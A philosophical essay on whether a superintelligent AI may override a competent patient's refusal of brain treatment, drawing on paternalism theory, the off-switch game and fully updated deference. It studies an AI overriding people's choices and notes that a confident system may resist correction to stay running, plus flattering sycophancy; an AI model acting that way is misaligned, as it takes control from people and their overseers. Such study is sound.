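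Even if pluralism is true, an assessor can also judge a choice to be bad when it is worse by every value the chooser holds. Suppose one treatment is safer, cheaper and more effective than another and alters the brain less. A patient who cares only about those four things and picks the other treatment is choosing badly by her own values. The option has to be worse in each respect, though. Chang notes that if two careers are on a par in every respect except salary, the better-paid one isn't necessarily better overall.

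Whether Mara has made an error about means depends on what she wants when she says she wants to stay as she is. If she wants to keep her memories and character for as long as possible, refusing the treatment defeats her purpose, because the decline will change them far more than the treatment would. The system would be right to press her on this. But if she wants to grow old without an engineered mind, refusing achieves that, even if she loses nearly everything else she values as a result.

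## Whether people keep authority over choices that are bad for them

Suppose the AI system can show that this would be a bad bargain, even by Mara's own values. She could agree and still ask what entitles anyone to treat her. Most people think that competent adults are allowed to make mistakes with their own lives, and that others may argue with them but not decide for them. It is harder to say whether this authority is more than a strong reason against interfering, which a large enough harm would outweigh.

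### Two ways in which a person's will can decide

In *Paternalism, Respect, and the Will*, Groll (2012) compares two patients who need a feeding tube to survive. Bob has had a stroke. He understands that the surgery carries little risk and would do him a lot of good, but doesn't think it is worth the risk. Carl is confused about where he is, doesn't grasp the risks and benefits, and believes his doctor is part of a conspiracy. He refuses surgery as firmly as Bob does. He has never been competent, so he has left no earlier instructions.

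Perhaps neither man should have the tube. The person who decides on Carl's behalf might conclude that forcing surgery on him would be traumatic enough to do more harm than good. She might also think it is good for Carl to shape his own life as far as he can. If these considerations outweigh all the others, Carl's will is what Groll calls substantially decisive, meaning that it happens to be the heaviest factor in a judgement about what is good for him.

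Bob's will is structurally decisive, meaning that his refusal settles the matter and his doctor should not be weighing up what is good for him. Groll imagines a doctor who does weigh it up, gives great weight to Bob's wishes, and tells him she has decided against surgery because he doesn't want it. Bob gets what he asked for, but he could fairly object that the decision was never hers to make. Most definitions of paternalism do not capture what is wrong here, because they require the paternalist to act against someone's will.

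Mara could be in Bob's position. The system might calculate that forced treatment would distress her so much that she would be better off without it. It would then leave her alone, but only until the calculation changed, for example because someone had invented a treatment she wouldn't notice.

Groll also explains why better evidence doesn't defeat a refusal the way it defeats a claim. A doctor who knows that a statement is false has no reason to believe it just because someone asserts it. But she can have a reason to comply with a demand that she knows will do no good, because of who made it. If Mara said that her memory would be fine at 80, a 99.9% forecast would be an excellent reason not to believe her. The forecast can't show that her refusal is false, because a refusal is not a prediction.

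### What makes it wrong to overrule Bob

Groll considers two explanations. One is the authority account, on which anyone whose will is intact (functions properly) has authority over decisions about their own good. Bob has this authority and Carl does not.

Groll tests this account on two employers. Eleanor bans trans fats from her company's cafeteria purely for her employees' good, although they all oppose the ban. Zella introduces the same ban after her employees petition for it, but she does so because she thinks it will be good for them, and she doesn't believe she needs their permission. Neither woman treats her employees' will as structurally decisive, so the authority account seems to condemn both, but Groll thinks only Eleanor acts wrongly.

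He therefore prefers the sound-judgment account, which is based on the paternalist's attitude. On this account, it is wrong to deny someone with an intact will the final say when part of the reason is that one expects them to fail to exercise a capacity for sound judgment. Eleanor expects this of her employees, but Zella does not. Carl lacks the capacity altogether, so he cannot fail to exercise it.

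This describes Mara's situation closely. On Groll's account, a paternalist only has to think that the other person is judging less well than the paternalist would, even if that person isn't judging badly. A superintelligent assessor would believe that about everyone. But Groll admits that he hasn't explained why it is wrong to act on such a belief when it is justified, which he calls a hard question. The authority account at least has a direct answer for medicine, which is that the decision belongs to the patient. The case against that account relies on a cafeteria example, where it is much less clear that anyone has a right to decide.

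Groll (2018), in *Paternalism and Rights*, proposes that competent people have a right to be the only ones who act solely, or overridingly, for their own good. Rob hides his own car keys so that his friend Fatima can't drive to a loud concert that might damage her hearing. On this view he wrongs her, because he acts for her good without caring whether she would authorise it. Presents and surprise parties are usually innocent because the giver can assume permission. Many people will think Rob may do as he likes with his own keys. Mara doesn't need such a broad right, because she asks only that nobody alter her brain.

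### Predicting a choice and making one

AI systems may soon be able to tell what patients would choose without asking them. *Autonomy-based criticisms of the patient preference predictor* (Jardas, Wasserman and Wendler, 2022) describes the predictor as a proposed algorithm that would predict which treatments patients would prefer when they are unable to decide. In *Messy autonomy*, John (2018) finds it troubling to rely on such predictions in life-or-death cases, and discusses the suggestion that this unease comes from worry about disrespecting patients' autonomy.

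Whether the worry is justified depends on what autonomy means. In *Why Decision-making Capacity Matters*, Schwan distinguishes authenticity, which is having one's life go in line with one's deepest commitments, from sovereignty, which is controlling what is properly one's own to control. Chris, a Christian Scientist, arrives at a hospital unconscious and needing a blood transfusion that his faith forbids. Doctors who withhold it respect his authenticity, although he has made no decision. Hugo has recently started a low-carb diet, but when a friend offers to pick up his lunch, he asks for a sandwich instead of a salad. The salad may fit his commitments equally well or better, but the friend should still bring the sandwich because Hugo's lunch is his to control.

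A perfect predictor could secure authenticity for someone like Chris, and an accurate prediction is better than a relative's guess. The predictor could not give anyone sovereignty, because a predicted choice is not a choice the person has made. An unconscious patient loses nothing by this. But if the system was certain that Mara would refuse treatment and cancelled it without asking her, she would get the result she wanted without a chance to ask another question or change her mind. If Ruth Chang is right that committing to an option can create a new reason for it, Mara would also lose the chance to create that reason.

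The philosopher Mainz thinks that Jardas and colleagues have answered a range of objections based on autonomy, but adds one about higher-order preferences, which are preferences about preferences. One way to develop the idea is to imagine a patient who would refuse a treatment but would hate for an algorithm to predict this and act on it. The algorithm could predict the second wish too, but respecting it would require not using the prediction about treatment.

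Predictors become more dangerous when a patient can speak and contradicts the prediction. If the system had predicted that Mara would accept, it might treat her refusal as an error that needs explaining. It would then be using a tool meant for people who cannot decide as evidence that she cannot decide.

### Whether knowing better gives a right to decide

Joseph Raz's account of authority seems at first to favour the system. According to the normal justification thesis in his book *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), one person normally has authority over another if the second would better follow the reasons that apply to her by treating the first person's instructions as binding than by deciding for herself. Air traffic controllers have authority over pilots partly because pilots avoid more collisions by obeying them than by relying on their own eyes. The system could meet this condition without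 imposing foreign values on Mara, because the reasons that apply to her include her own aims. It would seem to meet the condition if, in decisions like this one, she would get 80 out of 100 right by herself and 99 by following the system.

Raz added a second condition, that the thesis gives authority only over matters in which deciding correctly is more important than deciding for oneself. Few people would let a matchmaker assign them a husband or wife, even if the matchmaker's marriages were happier on average, because part of the value of a marriage lies in having chosen it. Mara can argue that choosing for herself matters in the same way when she decides how to grow old and whether to let others alter her brain. That argument doesn't apply to the dose of a drug, where getting the right answer is more important.

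How well this protects her depends on how firmly we read the condition. Suppose it asks us to compare two values. Let *v* be the value of deciding for oneself and *L* the loss from a wrong decision. Following the system cuts the chance of a wrong decision from 20% to 1%, so deciding for oneself is better only when

v > 0.19 × L

Making the system perfect would raise the bar only slightly, to 0.20 × *L*. But a loss ten times as large would raise the bar tenfold, and decades of mental decline are a very large loss. On this reading, Mara's will is at most substantially decisive. She gets firmer protection only if some decisions belong to the chooser regardless of the stakes.

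Even if the system had authority in Raz's sense, that alone would not entitle it to treat her by force. Its authority would mean that she ought to follow its instructions, but it is not always permissible to force people to do what they ought to do.

A more basic objection, which Groll reports from Stephen Darwall, is that Raz's account creates authority where there is none. A chess grandmaster could improve almost any amateur's play by giving orders, but no amateur is obliged to obey. David Estlund similarly argues against government by experts that knowing better than the rest of us doesn't make someone the boss. Expertise gives someone authority only with a further argument, which is sometimes available. In a burning building, for example, a person who knows the way out may push others towards it, because they almost certainly want to get out and there is no time to ask. That justification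 doesn't apply to Mara, because the system has had plenty of time to ask her and she has answered.

### Acting on a true belief about someone's judgement

Some philosophers think paternalism is wrong because it is insulting. On Jonathan Quong's view, which Begon summarises in *Recent Work on: Paternalism*, the paternalist acts on a negative judgement about another person's ability to look after their own interests, and so treats them as having a lower status.

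David Enoch objects that there may be nothing wrong with the judgement. Whether someone has an ability is a question of fact, and people should believe what the evidence strongly supports. If the evidence shows that a friend will choose badly, believing this does not wrong him. This is a problem for anyone who defends Mara by saying that the system insults her, because that complaint becomes weaker as the assessor's evidence improves.

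Enoch himself thinks the wrong lies in acting on the belief. In an example he borrows from Quong, a friend asks for a loan, and the lender knows the friend will spend it on something bad for himself, perhaps drugs. The friend can still ask what business that is of the lender's. For Enoch, the friend's autonomy gives the lender an exclusionary reason, which is Raz's term for a reason not to act on certain other reasons. Raz's own example is Ann, a banker who has to decide on an investment after an exhausting day. Her tiredness is a reason not to act on her assessment of the investment, but it doesn't make the investment any worse. Similarly, Mara's autonomy is a reason not to treat her on the ground of her decline, but it doesn't make that decline any less likely or less bad.

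This answers, at least in outline, the question Groll left open. It explains how the assessor can be right about Mara and still act wrongly by overruling her. It doesn't explain why her autonomy should have such force, and some philosophers deny that autonomy has it.

### Weighing a person's good against their will

In *Paternalism and Exclusion*, Van Oosterum (2024) argues against the idea that autonomy excludes a person's good as a reason for interfering. He adapts a case from Richard Arneson in which Tom is bitterly disappointed, perhaps because someone else has adopted the rabbit he wanted, and intends to kill himself. Tom knows he will probably change his mind but doesn't care. He is neither mentally ill nor incompetent, and his friends have failed to talk him out of it.

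Van Oosterum thinks that stopping Tom is justified, and that defenders of exclusion cannot explain why. If Tom's autonomy excludes his good, then no amount of good can count, even the whole of the rest of his life. If a large enough amount can outweigh his autonomy, then his autonomy is only one more consideration to weigh against his good. Defenders could limit what autonomy excludes, for instance by counting a person's good once the harm passes a threshold, but van Oosterum argues that every such limit is either arbitrary or gives the wrong answer in some cases.

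He would weigh the reasons directly. A person's good always counts in favour of interfering, their autonomy counts against it, and other facts make each reason stronger or weaker. Tom has a great deal to lose, and the choice doesn't seem very significant even to him, so his friends are allowed to stop him. A Jehovah's Witness who refuses a blood transfusion is expressing a religious conviction, which is a more valuable use of autonomy and harder to outweigh.

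Jason Hanna goes further in *In Our Best Interest* (2018). He holds that interfering in someone's affairs is permissible whenever it serves their best interests and wrongs nobody else. Those interests include more than health, so the distress of being forced and the value of running one's own life would both count. But we have granted that refusing is worse for Mara overall. If forcing her would still leave her better off despite the distress and the loss of control, Hanna's view would support treating her. The argument for collapse would then be unnecessary, because the system could assess her as able to decide and treat her anyway.

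Tom's case supports this less than it seems to. Davies (2017), in *Paternalism and evaluative shift*, observes that people who want to interfere often rely on a hunch that nobody competent would choose so foolishly. It is hard to believe that Tom is competent, as we are told, when he would die over a rabbit while expecting to feel better soon. If our reaction depends on that doubt, it is weak evidence about whether to overrule competent people. Tom's friends also only need to delay him until his mood passes. Mara's refusal, by contrast, is stable and matters to her, and the treatment would permanently alter her brain. On van Oosterum's own scheme, these facts considerably strengthen her side.

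Limited exclusion is also more common than van Oosterum allows. In Raz's example, Colin promises his wife to decide about their son's schooling only on the basis of the boy's interests. The promise excludes Colin's career as a reason, but it doesn't excuse him from being fair to other people. Nobody can list in advance every reason the promise doesn't exclude, but it still binds him. Autonomy might likewise exclude a person's good as a reason in most cases but not in a few extreme ones.

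Weighing has a particular drawback when the assessor is far better informed than the chooser. Somebody has to do the weighing, and if the system does it, Mara's will is at most substantially decisive. The system could measure her decline very precisely, but it cannot learn from any forecast how much it matters that her life is her own to run. Van Oosterum replies to a similar worry that opponents of paternalism also impose a view about which reasons should win. They do, but only once, as a general rule, and each person then decides for themselves.

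### Authority only for the competent

Groll's authority account covers only people with intact wills, and the right he described in 2018 belongs only to competent people. The argument for collapse includes the claim that Mara is not competent, so defending her by appealing to her authority would assume what is in dispute.

Groll notices part of the problem in a footnote. He says a defective will cannot simply consist of making poor choices, or there would be no difference between Carl and Bob. This rules out defining a defective will as one that chooses poorly, but a test of how people decide could still become a test of what they decide if the assessor treats a poor choice as evidence that something else is wrong.

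Schwan separates authority from competence. In his view, whether a decision is properly a person's to control depends on what kind of decision it is, and decisions about one's own body are an obvious example of those that are. He imagines Dilara, who has moderate dementia, lacks capacity and needs dialysis. She refuses it because she wants her blood to stay in her body. Schwan thinks her refusal carries weight whatever her abilities are, though other considerations may outweigh it. If he is right, proving that Mara was incompetent would not remove her authority.

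Schwan argues that capacity matters because it is evidence of what a patient's deepest commitments favor. A patient who understands and reasons well will probably choose what fits those commitments, so doctors who do as she asks are likely to respect both her sovereignty and her authenticity. To show that capacity matters only as evidence, Schwan describes two cancer patients who both choose chemotherapy, Jill, who has capacity, and Jack, who does not. He argues that if doctors knew for certain that both had chosen against their own deepest commitments, they would have no autonomy-based reason to treat the two differently.

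This breaks the circle, but it could leave Mara worse off. An assessor that knew her commitments thoroughly would no longer need her capacity as evidence of them. If it found that refusing went against those commitments, it would have to weigh them against her control over her body, as it would for Dilara, and her competence would not settle the matter. On Schwan's view, everyone has some authority, but nobody has the kind that Bob has. Anyone who wants Mara to have more authority than this has to keep the link between authority and competence and avoid the circle another way.

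### Authority as a limit on evidence

One such answer is that people's authority over their choices limits what others may count as proof that they lack it. If a country let every competent adult vote, but its officials treated a vote for the opposition as proof of incompetence, its citizens would have no real right to choose a government. Treating a bad choice as proof of incompetence would likewise leave people with no real right to make bad choices, which is why lawmakers rejected the outcome test. Anyone who thinks that competent people may make bad choices must therefore deny that the badness of a choice alone can prove incompetence.

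An assessor could suspect that Mara's reasoning is faulty without being entitled to remove her authority on the basis of her refusal. One might object that her rights don't change what her refusal is evidence of. If harmful refusals usually come from people who cannot reason, Enoch would say that the assessor should believe this. But institutions often refuse to act on good evidence. A court will not normally hear what a defendant told her lawyer in confidence, however revealing, because defendants could not otherwise speak freely to their lawyers. The rule limits what the court may use to convict her, but people can still believe what they like.

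The presumption of capacity can protect her before anyone has established that she is competent. This may seem circular, but the presumption of innocence works in the same way. It applies during the trial, when nobody yet knows whether defendants are guilty, and it protects some who are.

The harder question is how much evidence to exclude. In the earlier example of 1,000 people, 30 faulty reasoners and 95 sound ones made harmful refusals. An inspection of their reasoning missed 10% of the faulty reasoners and wrongly failed 5% of the sound ones. Suppose that faulty reasoning amounts to incapacity, and that an assessor may overrule someone only if that person is more likely than not to lack capacity.

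| Weight given to the harm | Incapable refusers protected (of 30) | Capable refusers overruled (of 95) |
|---|---|---|
| Enough by itself | 30 | 95 |
| Can support a fault that the inspection has found | 27 | About 5 |
| None | 0 | 0 |

Only 49% of people who fail the inspection reason faultily, because sound reasoners are so numerous that many fail by mistake. An assessor that ignored the harm could therefore never overrule anyone. Among those who fail and have also made a harmful refusal, 85% reason faultily. A complete ban on considering the harm would leave people who need protection without it, at least while inspections are this inaccurate. If the inspection wrongly failed only 1% of sound reasoners, 83% of those who failed would reason faultily, and the assessor would not need to consider the harm.

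The middle rule looks best. The harm a choice would do can be a reason to inspect how the person decided, as in Feinberg's case of the axe, and it can add weight to a fault found there, but it can't substitute for a fault. This fits the English Mental Capacity Act, which lets an assessor take account of an unwise choice but not find incapacity on that ground alone.

The same limit has to apply to the standard of competence. Begon warns that setting the standard can be paternalistic if those who set it already mistrust people inclined to make certain choices. An assessor that could not use Mara's refusal as proof of incompetence might raise the standard until she failed. To prevent this, somebody would have to set the standard before knowing what she had chosen.

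The middle rule lets harmful refusals stand when the inspection misses people who are unable to decide. This problem is worst if the argument for collapse is right about how rarely sound reasoners make such refusals. Suppose they do so only once in 1,000 times. Of the people who refuse harmfully and pass the inspection, about 77% would then be faulty reasoners. A defender of authority could compare letting all these refusals stand to acquitting defendants who are probably guilty, but when the refusals are fatal, many people will find this unacceptable. A better inspection that missed only one faulty reasoner in 1,000 would reduce the figure to about 3%.

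## Whether a superintelligent system should hold back from using what it knows

Limits on what an assessor may infer from a harmful choice help Mara only if the assessor keeps to them. When deciding whether she has capacity, the AI system would have to set aside its knowledge that she will probably lose decades of good health by refusing. This is a form of epistemic restraint, which means deliberately not forming, using or acting on a judgement that one has good evidence for. A teacher practises it when she recognises a pupil's handwriting on an anonymous exam paper and tries to mark the paper as if she had not.

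### Four forms of restraint

The system could hold back at four different points between gathering its evidence and treating Mara.

| Form of restraint | What the system would do in Mara's case | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Not forming the judgement | Forecast her decline but never work out whether refusing is bad for her | It could not warn her of a mistake it had avoided noticing |
| Not using harm as evidence of incapacity | Judge her reasoning as if her refusal were harmless | It would miss some people who are unable to decide |
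| Not acting on the verdict | Conclude that she is wrong and leave her untreated | If it applied to everyone, it would abandon people who cannot decide |
| Leaving the verdict to others | Give evidence to a court, which decides | The court might simply repeat the system's opinion |

Not forming the judgement is the least attractive of these forms of restraint. Mara needed the forecast, and a system that can forecast her decline already has most of the information that makes her refusal look unwise. Not forming a judgement makes more sense for questions that nobody has asked. To work out what a perfectly informed Mara would choose, the system might have to search her messages, her medical records and her brain. She could object to the search whatever the system found.

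A system can know that a decision would cause harm without treating that harm as evidence of incapacity. The restriction applies only to that inference. Under the milder rule defended earlier, the harm can still add weight to a fault that an inspection has found. If the inspection finds no fault, Mara keeps her decision under either rule.

Any opponent of hard paternalism wants the system not to act on its verdict that a capable person is making a mistake. It would be wrong for the system to hold back in the same way with people who really cannot decide. Carl, the confused man who thought his doctor was part of a conspiracy, needed somebody to decide for him.

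The system could also leave the verdict to a judge, who has an authority that it lacks. The court could hear the evidence about Mara's reasoning first and reach a provisional view, so that the forecast doesn't influence how it sees her thinking. It could then hear the forecast only to check that she has understood it.

The judge also might not be able to follow the evidence. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theories of government assume that those who govern and those they govern have roughly comparable minds. A legislature can let a central bank set interest rates because it can still monitor the bank and take the power back. If the expert understands its supervisors far better than they understand it, they may be unable to supervise it in practice. A judge who relied on the system's account of Mara's brain would be in that position, though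 the judge could still talk to Mara.

### Nagel's case for restraint in politics

Liberals ask people not to use the state to enforce contested religious and moral views, even views they are sure are true. This is puzzling, because someone who believes that her neighbour is heading for damnation seems to have an excellent reason to stop him. Scepticism about such views would explain the demand, but would give a devout person who rejects scepticism no reason to be tolerant. In *Moral Conflict and Political Legitimacy*, Nagel (1987) proposed that forcing people to do something requires more justification than believing something. He called the resulting attitude epistemological restraint.

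Nagel asked what he would want others to do if he were a Christian Scientist with a treatable illness. He thought the religion was false and would still be false if he believed in it, which counted in favour of treatment. But he also did not want other people to override his religious beliefs, whatever they happened to be.

The answer depends on how we describe what the doctors would be doing. A Catholic who wants to restrict Protestant worship may say he is saving Protestants from damnation, but they would deny this. He could instead say he is stopping people from doing something they want to do. Everyone would accept that as true, but people disagree about whether satisfying a desire has any value in itself. "Preventing them from practising their religion" is a better description because both sides can accept it and see why it matters.

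When people disagree, Nagel thought that someone could appeal to the truth of a belief to justify coercion only if two conditions held:

1. The person can show others the basis for the belief, so that they have what he has and can judge for themselves. Evidence and arguments can be shared in this way, but faith and revelation cannot.
2. If the others are wrong, there is probably an explanation of their error that is not circular. It must point to something like poor evidence or a bad inference, and not just to their failure to believe the truth.

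These conditions do not require agreement. Reasonable people still disagree about welfare or defence after hearing all the arguments, and a majority may act on its view anyway.

The forecast of Mara's decline does well by this standard, since the system can publish its record and other people can check it. The claim that her reasoning is faulty meets the standard only if somebody can identify the fault. If the only sign of a fault is that she refuses what the system recommends, the explanation of her error is circular. Feinberg made the same complaint about inferring an illness from a choice. The claim that a clear mind matters more to her than an unengineered one is the most doubtful. Nagel thought that some moral disagreements, such as that over abortion, end in a bare confrontation between personal convictions. If Mara and the system agree on every fact and each still thinks the other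 has the priorities wrong, their disagreement may be of this kind.

In a footnote, Nagel suggested that restraint might also exclude conclusions based on exceptionally subtle reasoning that nobody can test in any other way. He did not pursue the idea, but it could apply to many of a superintelligent system's conclusions about how people should live. It would not exclude medical forecasts, because people can wait and see whether they come true.

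The argument has limits as a defence of Mara. Nagel accepted paternalism towards people who are seriously demented, psychotic or radically misinformed. He would want others to stop him from drinking lye during a psychotic episode, because no other value competes with his safety. He also never settled the case of the Christian Scientist, still asking near the end of the article how far religious toleration could be upheld against the value of health. His restraint applies only to institutions that people cannot escape and that use force, so a private adviser is still free to argue.

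### Raz's objection

Joseph Raz criticised this kind of liberalism in 1990. His targets included John Rawls, who also wanted citizens to leave the truth of their deepest beliefs out of political argument. *A Defense of Truth-Abstinence in Political Liberalism* counts Raz among the critics who think that political justification needs truth. As Feltham explains the objection in *Value Engaged*, many reasonable moral views are false, so anyone who wants policies to be acceptable to the people who hold them must say why that acceptability matters. This seems hard to do without claiming that something is true.

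If Raz is right, a system that leaves Mara untreated is not being neutral. It must be relying on a moral claim, such as that her life is hers to run, and be confident enough in that claim to let her decline. This seems correct. It does little to undermine Nagel's view, since he described liberal impartiality as a substantive moral position that some people would reject. But it rules out the modest-sounding defence that the system holds back because it has no view about values.

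Feltham tries to supply the missing reason. People understand their lives through their beliefs about what is valuable, and being able to endorse the course of one's own life is good even if some of those beliefs are mistaken. This fits Mara well. But Feltham treats being able to endorse one's life as one value among several, which other reasons can sometimes outweigh, so her will carries weight but isn't always decisive.

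Nagel later rejected his epistemological argument. Price (2000), in *Epistemological Restraint—Revisited*, reports this change of mind but thinks a version of the argument is coherent. David Enoch still doubts that anyone can coherently believe a view is true and also think it cannot justify anything to other reasonable people.

Edenberg (2025), in *Disagreement, Public Reason, and Epistemic Abstinence*, offers a way to avoid some of this by separating three questions that philosophers often conflate: what a person should believe after discovering a disagreement, how she should treat the people who disagree with her, and how a political community should manage disagreement. Edenberg thinks political liberals do best to say nothing about the first.

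Separating belief from action is useful in Mara's case. Since she knows far less neurology than the system does, her disagreement would give it little reason to lower its 99.9% confidence. That doesn't settle whether it may treat her. The system could hold back from acting without pretending to doubt its conclusion, but it would have to deceive itself to hold back from believing it. Enoch's account of autonomy, as a reason not to act on certain other reasons, also doesn't require the system to change its belief.

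### Relevant evidence that courts exclude

Courts refuse to use some evidence they know is relevant, besides what defendants tell their lawyers in confidence. Suppose a tenant falls on a broken stair and the landlord then mends it. American federal courts will not let the tenant use the repair to prove that the landlord was negligent. The repair may well suggest that he knew the stair was dangerous, but if courts used it against him, landlords would have a reason to leave stairs broken. The court may still hear about the repair for another purpose, such as showing who controlled the building.

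Courts exclude some other evidence because people tend to misjudge it. A prosecutor generally can't use a defendant's past crimes to show that he is the sort of person who would commit another, partly because jurors might give them too much weight.

A superintelligent assessor would weaken the case for these protective rules, because it could weigh each fact correctly. In the earlier population of 1,000, it would know that a harmful refusal raised the chance of faulty reasoning only to 24%. If human bias were the only reason to disregard harm when assessing capacity, a well-calibrated system would not need the rule.

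Even a perfect court would need the rule about repairs, because the rule isn't there to correct bias. Similarly, the best argument for excluding harm as proof of incapacity is that the exclusion protects people's power to make bad choices. An assessor that never misses a bad choice threatens that power more than a careless one does. The rule about repairs also shows that a court can use a fact for one purpose and not for another. An assessor could likewise use harm to decide whom to inspect but not to decide who fails.

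The comparison fails because a jury usually never hears the evidence a judge excludes, whereas an AI system that has made a forecast already has that information when it assesses the decision. Developers could build two systems, one to make the forecast and another to examine Mara's reasoning with only a list of what she had been told. The second system might predict that her refusal was dangerous, but it would not have access to the first system's level of confidence.

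### The off-switch game

Some AI researchers have tried to show that uncertainty can give a system a reason to hold back. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game in which a robot tries to do whatever is best for a human but isn't sure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait. If it waits, the human can let it go ahead or switch it off, and the robot treats her response as evidence about what is good for her.

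In Mara's case, the robot is the AI system and the action is to treat her against her will. Let *U* be the value to her of overriding her refusal, with zero for leaving her alone. If she were a perfect judge of her own good, she would permit the treatment whenever *U* was positive and block it whenever *U* was negative. The system's gain from deferring to her would be

E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

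where E stands for an average weighted by probability. The first term is the average result if she decides. The second is the best average the system can get by deciding alone. The gain is never negative, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that it is above zero whenever the robot thinks that *U* might be either positive or negative. Her decision is then like free information, which can help a rational agent and cannot hurt it.

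Suppose that overriding Mara is worth +10 if it is right and −20 if it is wrong, and that the system is 90% sure it is right. Overriding her then has an average value of 9 − 2 = 7. If she is a perfect judge, deferring to her has an average value of 9, because she blocks the treatment whenever it would be wrong. Deferring therefore gains 2. If the system is 99.9% sure, overriding is worth 9.97 and deferring 9.99, so the gain falls to 0.02.

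Real people make mistakes, so suppose Mara gets the answer wrong 5% of the time, whichever answer is right. At 99.9% confidence, deferring is worth 9.99 × 0.95, minus a tiny amount for the times she wrongly accepts. The result is about 9.49, which is less than 9.97.

| System's confidence that overriding is right | Gain from deferring to a perfect judge | Gain if the person errs 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
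| 90% | +2.00 | +1.45 |
| 99.9% | +0.02 | −0.48 |

If Mara is wrong in 5% of her decisions, deferring to her stops being worthwhile once the system is more than about 97.4% sure. If the system is 99.9% sure, deferring is worthwhile only if she is wrong less than about once in 500 decisions.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues anticipated this. They prove that if the robot is certain what the human's interests are, deferring to her is best only if she is perfectly rational. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch. In the version of the game where the human sometimes errs, they assume that mistakes become rarer as more is at stake. That assumption would hardly help Mara here, because it makes her less likely to accept a harmful treatment, while refusing a good one harms her most in this example.

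Later work reaches similar conclusions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes a balance designers would have to strike, since a robot that is too sure of itself has less reason to accept correction, and one that is too unsure keeps asking and gets little done. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that when the human is not fully rational, the robot will leave its off switch working only if it is uncertain. But uncertainty alone is not enough, because a system that is 99.9% sure is still slightly uncertain, and in the example above it does better by overriding her.

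These calculations use the system's confidence that overriding Mara would be good for her, not its forecast of her decline. If the system were only 60% sure that her refusal was a mistake, overriding her would have an average value of −2, and it would leave her alone. So uncertainty about her values can keep the system from overriding her for as long as it remains uncertain.

Counting the insult of compulsion as part of *U* protects Mara however sure the system is, but only if the insult outweighs the benefit of treatment. Suppose being overruled lowers *U* by 12 whatever else happens. If the right treatment adds 10, overriding her is worth −2 and the system leaves her alone. But if the treatment added 20, overriding her would be worth +8, and her will would again be only one factor weighed against others.

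### Fully updated deference

Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection to this approach is called the problem of fully updated deference. If an AI system defers to people because they know something it doesn't, it has a reason to learn what they know. Once it has learned everything it can from watching and questioning them, it has no further reason to defer.

Mara's refusal is an example of this. Suppose again that she errs 5% of the time. If the system was 90% sure that overriding her was right, her refusal should lower its confidence to about 32%, and overriding her then looks like a very bad choice. If it was 99.9% sure, her refusal lowers its confidence only to about 98.1%, and overriding her still has an average value of about 9.4. The system has given her answer the weight it deserves and still concludes that it should treat her. Asking her again would not help if she would give the same answer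 for the same reasons.

Designers could try to keep the system permanently unsure by making it believe that people's behaviour reveals little about what is good for them, but this would remove its reason for deferring, which was that their choices were informative. If designers instead gave it an uncertainty that no evidence could resolve, it would average over the possibilities and act on the average, much as if it were certain. Worse, a system that expects to become certain later may have a reason to resist correction now, so that it is still running to use what it learns.

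It may also become certain of the wrong thing. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a popular account of the dispute, describes a hypothetical AI system built to serve human preferences. The system plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour and is unsure only what that colour is. It therefore has a reason to ask people which colour they prefer, but not whether they want the paperclips. A system that wrongly assumed Mara's good consisted in cognitive health might likewise consult her on everything except whether to treat her.

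This example suggests a better argument from uncertainty, based on the doubts of the people who build and regulate the system. They may doubt its judgement even when the system does not, because they can't be sure that it has understood what matters to Mara. Their doubt is a reason to impose a rule that still applies when the system becomes confident. But their doubts might fade too, so a complete case for restraint also needs the claim that some decisions belong to the person who makes them.

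A rule that others can enforce can also protect people from domination. The political philosopher Philip Pettit defines freedom as the absence of domination, meaning that nobody has uncontrolled power to interfere in a person's life, whether or not they use it. Rost points out that on this view even a perfectly benevolent superintelligent ruler would dominate people who could not effectively challenge it. If Mara keeps her decision only because the system has calculated that she should, the system could still take it away. Rost thinks that better institutions alone can't solve the problem of domination when the gap in ability is permanent, and that new political theory is needed. That may be true of governing a country, but for a single operation, a hospital could require the patient's signature or a court order and keep the system away from the surgical equipment.

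### Developers' rules, and whether models follow them

AI developers try to build in restraint by publishing rules, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution, and training their models to follow them. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) quotes a rule from the Model Spec of that time about people in immediate danger. It says the assistant should try to prevent the harm without "overstepping or being judgemental about the situation or prescriptive about the solution". The assistant should suggest safety precautions and offer general advice. For someone in physical danger, this amounts to warning them without taking over.

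Ahmed and colleagues tested 16 models from six developers against 118 such rules, published by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. For each rule they used 20 test prompts written by a model, and other models judged whether the answers complied. When each developer's own models did the judging, Anthropic's models followed Anthropic's rules about 82% of the time, OpenAI's followed theirs 76%, and Google's 64%.

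One failure in five would be intolerable if the rule were "never overrule a person who can decide", but the figures don't show how often models break rules in ordinary use, because the researchers chose prompts to draw out both good and bad answers. The judging was also unreliable in places. Most models scored badly on the rule about immediate danger, partly because they had explained how to perform CPR. The judges read the rule as allowing only disclaimers and generic advice, so they marked down answers that might have saved a life. Ahmed and colleagues blame the rule's wording. A badly worded rule against being prescriptive could similarly lead Mara's system to avoid telling her plainly what it expected to happen.

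Models can also fail through sycophancy, flattering users and agreeing with them in a way that looks like respect. An April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model more sycophantic, although the Model Spec forbade this. A sycophantic system would have told Mara that her refusal was wise. She would have kept her decision, but without the honest opposition that helped her think it through.

The models in this study were far less capable than today's and only answered written messages. None had both a near-certain forecast of someone's future and the means to change it. Good behaviour in conversation is weak evidence of how a system would behave in that position, because a system may not apply a rule it learned in training to situations it didn't meet there.

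In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), who include staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, propose building AI systems that actively help people to flourish as well as avoiding harm. They warn that this could become paternalism if a system has hidden values and steers people towards them. Their remedy is to let people choose whether to authorise a system to hold them to their long-term aims, which they call consented guidance. They contrast this with "technocratic imposition", in which others define those aims or enforce them on people's behalf.

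If Mara had asked the system at 50 to push her hard whenever she neglected her health, she could hardly complain that it was pushing her now. But a request to be pushed does not authorize surgery. To rely on her earlier instructions, the system would need to show that they covered surgery against her will and that she had not since withdrawn them.

### What restraint costs

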